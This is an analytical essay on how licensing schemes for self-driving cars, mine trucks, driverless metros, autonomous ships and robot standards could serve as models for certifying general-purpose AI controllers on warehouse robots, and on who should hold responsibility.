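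The safer approach is to treat a controller's certificate much as courts treat a driver's license. Having a certificate would be some evidence of care, and running the controller without one, or outside its operating domain, would count heavily against the company responsible. If the certificate for version 4.3 excluded reflective pallets and the warehouse company assigned the controller to move them anyway, that would be much like giving car keys to an unqualified driver. If the certificate included those pallets because the developer had hidden its test results, the developer should bear most of the blame.

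Certification would also create records that developers might prefer not to have. A developer that runs 3,000 extra lifts and finds 240 misplaced pallets has produced strong evidence for a future claimant, while one that never ran the test can say it didn't know. Liability rules therefore have to make not knowing at least as expensive as knowing. The directive partly does this, because its standard is whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available, not whether the developer actually found it. A certifier could go further by requiring the test before the update reaches any truck.

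## Precedents for licensing an automated operator

Certificates for general-purpose AI controllers are still mostly an idea, though they could affect who pays after an accident. Governments have more experience with software that does one operator's job, such as driving a taxi, a mine truck or a metro train. They differ on who holds the permission to operate, what evidence they require for it and how the holder can lose it.

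### Google's software as the "driver"

In November 2015 Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how rules written for human drivers applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the self-driving software as the driver. It considered this more reasonable than looking for a human driver, since nobody in the car could drive it.

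The interpretation covered only the design that Google had described, and NHTSA could revoke it if new facts emerged. It was not a licence, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale either. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency tests some of them afterwards.

Calling the software a driver also solved less than Google had hoped. One federal standard requires certain warning lights to be visible to the driver, but NHTSA had no test for whether a light is visible to software, so it couldn't confirm that Google's car complied. Another requires a foot control for the brakes. Software can't operate a control by foot, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule.

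OSHA would have a similar problem if it declared an AI controller the operator of a forklift. The employer would then have to train the controller, and nobody has defined what training means for software.

### California's staged permits

California issues autonomous vehicle permits to companies. Since 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows a company to charge passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have received one for driverless testing.

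A company could originally apply for a later stage without completing the earlier ones. The rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) now require it to complete the stages in order, with 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

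The mileage requirement can expose an unsafe system, but evidence that a system is safe has to come mainly from other sources. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash is compatible with a rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles or so, while US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

California also still requires remote drivers to be licensed. They must have held a driving licence for three years, have no points on it, and be licensed for the type of vehicle. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also obey the limits on working hours that apply to drivers in the cab.

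### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, won approval to run a commercial service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The only formal power California's Department of Motor Vehicles had was to suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

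On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. According to the California State Assembly, it acted after claims that Cruise had paused the crash video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

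Cruise's case involved two different failures. The car pulled over as a safety response while someone was underneath it, a fault that engineers can look for and correct. The doubt about the video concerned whether the DMV could believe Cruise, and a software update would not have settled that.

In an earlier case, Pony.ai lost its permit mainly because of a technical fault. In 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign. The software had misread tiny rounding differences as evidence that the car had lost its position, and had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The company corrected the code, and by late 2022 the DMV had let it resume testing with a safety driver.

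### Restrictions and reports since 2026

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, speeds, locations and weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. The DMV had to negotiate similar restrictions with Cruise. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving was a restriction of this kind. When Waymo extended the pause to the whole country, it affected five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

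Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The rules set no penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and eventually lose the licence. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the regulator may depend on the company to report itself.

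The new data requirements are probably more useful. Companies must report system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by 3 metres per second or more. Such precise definitions let a regulator compare companies and count warning signs without waiting for injuries. The definitions would be easy to adapt to a forklift by lowering the speeds.

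A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the DMV wants reports of stuck cars. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. A warehouse with driverless trucks could use the same two rules when its fire alarm goes off.

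### Britain's careful and competent driver

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets up a scheme closer to operator certification. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation must list. An authorisation can cover one vehicle or a whole type. A type must be described narrowly enough for the assessment to apply equally to every vehicle in it, which is much the same idea as a machine type for human operators.

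Each authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it fit to drive itself. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. When nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a second licensed company can be made responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

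The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic offence, no longer passes the test in every place it is authorised to drive, or breaches a requirement. The secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate. Officials can demand documents and interviews, and a company that gives false information commits a crime. California's dealings with Cruise show why a regulator would want these powers.

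The Act requires principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation on ten draft principles, describes the standard mainly through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking extra care around vulnerable people.

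Britain's driving test officials have worked with the vehicle approval agency to turn the framework examiners use into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. This is probably the closest of these schemes to an operator's test for software. The agencies intend to use the list first for commercial pilot projects.

The government considered requiring automated vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected the idea for now. Early fleets will be too small to prove they meet such a target, crash rates vary between types of road, and the results would arrive too late for the decision to authorise. The same objections apply to forklifts, where the fleet would need years to match the human record. But the "careful and competent" standard leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed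 it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

The full scheme can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). By September nobody had used it. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars the developer Wayve runs for Uber have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. So an operator can start work under the old rules while collecting evidence, much as a warehouse might begin with a driver on the truck.

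### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The rules also require manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, credible tests, continuous monitoring on the road and a device that records safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

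The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the first agreement will accept one another's vehicle approvals, while countries that belong only to the second, including the United States and China, don't have to. A forum official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

Traditional vehicle rules mostly set tests with a pass mark, such as a maximum braking distance. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use. This makes sense for software that no fixed test can cover, but it means the assessor judges the company's methods as much as the car, and a well-organised company can still be wrong about what its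 software will do.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not warehouse forklifts. An employer could still ask a forklift developer for a safety case and use it to compare the developer's tests with conditions in its own building.

### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

In 2008, Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, a mining region of Western Australia. Each can carry more than 200 tonnes of ore. A central system assigns each truck a route on a digital map of the mine. Each truck uses satellite positioning to stay on course and sensors to detect obstacles. Staff can supervise the trucks from Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

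The mine is arranged to suit the driverless trucks, which work inside a marked zone with controlled entrances. People on foot generally stay out of the zone. Any vehicle that enters with a driver must carry equipment that sends its location to the central system, so the trucks don't have to recognise it by camera alone.

Western Australia holds the mine operator responsible for safety under its work safety law and doesn't license the software that drives autonomous trucks. The operator must manage the risks of the whole site. The state published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015. Inspectors can order changes or prohibit an activity they consider dangerous, so an operator can lose permission for part of the work while the rest of the mine keeps operating.

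Rio Tinto said in 2017 that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since 2008. The figure is the company's own, but it is plausible because removing drivers and pedestrians leaves few people for a truck to hit. Collisions still occur. In 2014, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine turned across the path of a water cart driven by a person, and the two collided. The truck was following its assigned route, but the mine had not adequately managed changes to its digital roads, a mistake that a certificate for the truck's driving would not have covered.

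### Metros and ships

Metro trains have run without drivers since the early 1980s. By 2018 the International Association of Public Transport had counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. These trains follow fixed tracks, conventional signalling keeps them apart, and many stations have platform doors that stop people from falling onto the rails. The software needs little of the judgement that a forklift driver uses, because engineers have removed most of the situations that call for it.

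The organisation that runs the railway usually holds the permission. On London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, trains drive themselves with a trained member of staff on board. The operating company needs a safety certificate from the rail regulator, based on its safety management system, and must renew it at least every five years.

Even a simple automated task can fail because of a fault in the connection between the software and the machine. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction signal to the motors had broken, and the control system did not detect it. The software's record on other trains would not have revealed this fault, which supports testing each installed machine separately.

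Shipping has moved more slowly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that can operate with few or no people on board. Its timetable called for a voluntary version in 2026 and a mandatory one in force in 2032, with trial use in between. The country where a ship is registered would certify it for stated modes of operation and conditions.

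IMO working groups agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. The IMO's code for these ships therefore changes where the crew works more than who is responsible for the ship. In open water, a master ashore usually has several minutes to respond, far longer than a forklift supervisor has before a collision.

### China's robot grades and Singapore's envelopes

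China published a national system of standards for humanoids and other AI-driven robots on 28 February 2026. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) describes its six parts, which cover common terms, AI models and data, limbs and components, whole machines, safety and ethics, and applications. The first part includes five grades of robot intelligence, modelled loosely on the levels used for self-driving cars.

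According to Robot Today, a robot keeps its grade when it moves to another workplace. North American standards instead require an assessment of each application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular workspace, so an integrator there would have to assess a graded Chinese robot from the beginning.

A grade that is valid from one workplace to the next resembles a crane operator's certificate, and would save buyers some work if the tests were good. But a high grade could hide uneven skills, and it would have to change when the developer replaced the model. A grade alone also doesn't authorise a warehouse to put a robot to work. The sixth part of China's scheme does cover performance in particular settings, such as factories and care homes, so in practice it may differ less from the North American approach than Robot Today suggests.

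The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), by the US standards organisation ASTM International and Singapore's standards body, Enterprise Singapore, takes the opposite approach. It recommends certifying robots for specific "operational envelopes", such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock, "rather than general-purpose claims". It also recommends that assessors check the algorithm, the module and the complete system, and repeat the checks throughout the robot's life.

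According to the white paper, a robot model with 95% accuracy in a laboratory often falls to 60% in the field. It cites no experiment for those numbers, so they are best read as a warning rather than a measurement. Its examples from Singapore are more convincing. In 2018, robots from different manufacturers blocked one another in the corridors of Changi General Hospital because they couldn't communicate, though each might have passed a test alone. Automated shuttles on the resort island of Sentosa keep a safety driver until they meet a national standard's requirements for cybersecurity and managing software updates.

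The paper is a proposal for future standards. An envelope such as "loading dock" still needs a list of tasks, because unloading cartons and moving leaking drums can happen at the same dock.

### Who holds the permission

| Case | Who is responsible | Main limits | Main evidence | How permission is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxis | Company with a state permit | Roads, speeds, weather, fleet size | Test miles, safety case, continuing reports | DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
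| Britain's full scheme | Self-driving entity; separate operator for some journeys | Listed places and circumstances | Assessment against the safety principles | Minister varies, suspends or withdraws it |
| UN regulation | Vehicle manufacturer | Approved vehicle type and its design limits | Safety management audit, safety case, tests, monitoring | National authority withdraws approval |
| Western Australian mines | Mine operator | Controlled zone on one site | Site risk assessment and safety system | Inspector prohibits the activity |
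| British metros | Railway operator | The railway described in its certificate | Safety management system | Regulator revokes or doesn't renew the certificate |
| Ships under the IMO's plans | Ship's company, with a human master | Stated modes and conditions | Risk assessment, tests | Country of registration withdraws the certificate |

All of these permissions belong to companies rather than to the software, because a company can answer questions, pay compensation and change how it works after an accident. The permissions also vary more by place than by task. A robotaxi is still driving when it moves to new streets or heavier rain, and a mine truck is still hauling ore when the road changes.

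Britain's division of responsibility between two companies suits a warehouse better than California's single permit holder, because the developer or integrator could be responsible for the controller and the employer for its daily work. But the Act doesn't say how a developer and an integrator should divide responsibility, so they would still need to choose which of them was the responsible entity.

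### A controller with a new task every hour

The road permits are a good model for listing where a humanoid may work and who is responsible for it, but they depend on a fixed task. A humanoid at a private warehouse might pack orders, move totes and clear broken pallets in one morning.

When a machine has one fixed task, all its operating hours provide evidence about that task. The British government cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The software and the roads changed during those miles, but the task was always driving. A humanoid that works 5,000 hours a year, split equally among 12 tasks, spends only about 417 hours on each. If it injures nobody all year, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim of at most one injury per 1,667 hours overall, but only one per 139 hours for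 any single task. There would be even less evidence for rare tasks, which may well be the most dangerous.

Limits on driving are also fairly easy to check from outside the software. A separate system can use a map and a speed sensor to detect whether a car is on a freeway or travelling too fast. It is harder to check whether a humanoid robot is still clearing broken pallets or has started moving the paint tins that fell off one. If the robot's own controller identifies which task it is doing, an error could take the robot outside its permission without setting off an alarm.

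An employer could avoid part of this problem by defining tasks in terms of what ordinary equipment can measure. The warehouse's stock system might release only approved product codes to the robot, a load cell might block lifts over 15 kilograms, and a locked rack might hold the tools the robot isn't allowed to use. The rule "no paint above 2 metres" is much easier to enforce than "take care with liquids". These checks need to be reliable because the robot changes task so often. At 16 changes a day, 300 days a year, it makes 4,800 changes a year. If one change in 1,000 starts a job outside the permission, that happens about five times a year for each robot.

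Another solution, as in the mines, is to keep people away. This would work for a night shift or a fenced packing cell, but not for a humanoid that has to work among people. A warehouse could compromise by closing an aisle only during the riskier tasks and reopening it when the robot goes back to handling totes.

Problems on private sites are also harder for a regulator to discover. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV learned about stuck robotaxis only from social media and news reports, which was possible because they were stuck in public view. Passers-by won't see a robot blocking a fire door inside a warehouse, and workers may fear for their jobs if they complain. A permit for private sites would therefore need stronger reporting duties than one for roads, including a way for staff to report directly to whoever granted the permit.

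The hardest case is a task that the permission doesn't list. A robot with permission for 12 tasks can switch among them without new approval, but developers sell general-purpose controllers on the promise that they can take on other tasks too. Britain's Act allows officials to vary an authorisation only if they could grant the changed version as a new authorisation, so under a similar rule each added task would need its own evidence. That is cautious, but it would probably be too slow for an employer who wants the robot to help with a burst pipe the same day.

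An authority could instead approve a company's procedure for adding tasks, as authorities approve a manufacturer's safety management system under the UN regulation. The company might allow new jobs with light, dry goods after ten supervised attempts, require a full evaluation for anything heavy or high up, and ban chemicals. An auditor would check a sample of the company's decisions. Of these models, only this one could plausibly keep up with a controller that learns new jobs every week. But the authority would have to trust the company's account of what happened between audits, so a company that hid a failed trial should lose the right to approve its own tasks, even if nobody was hurt.
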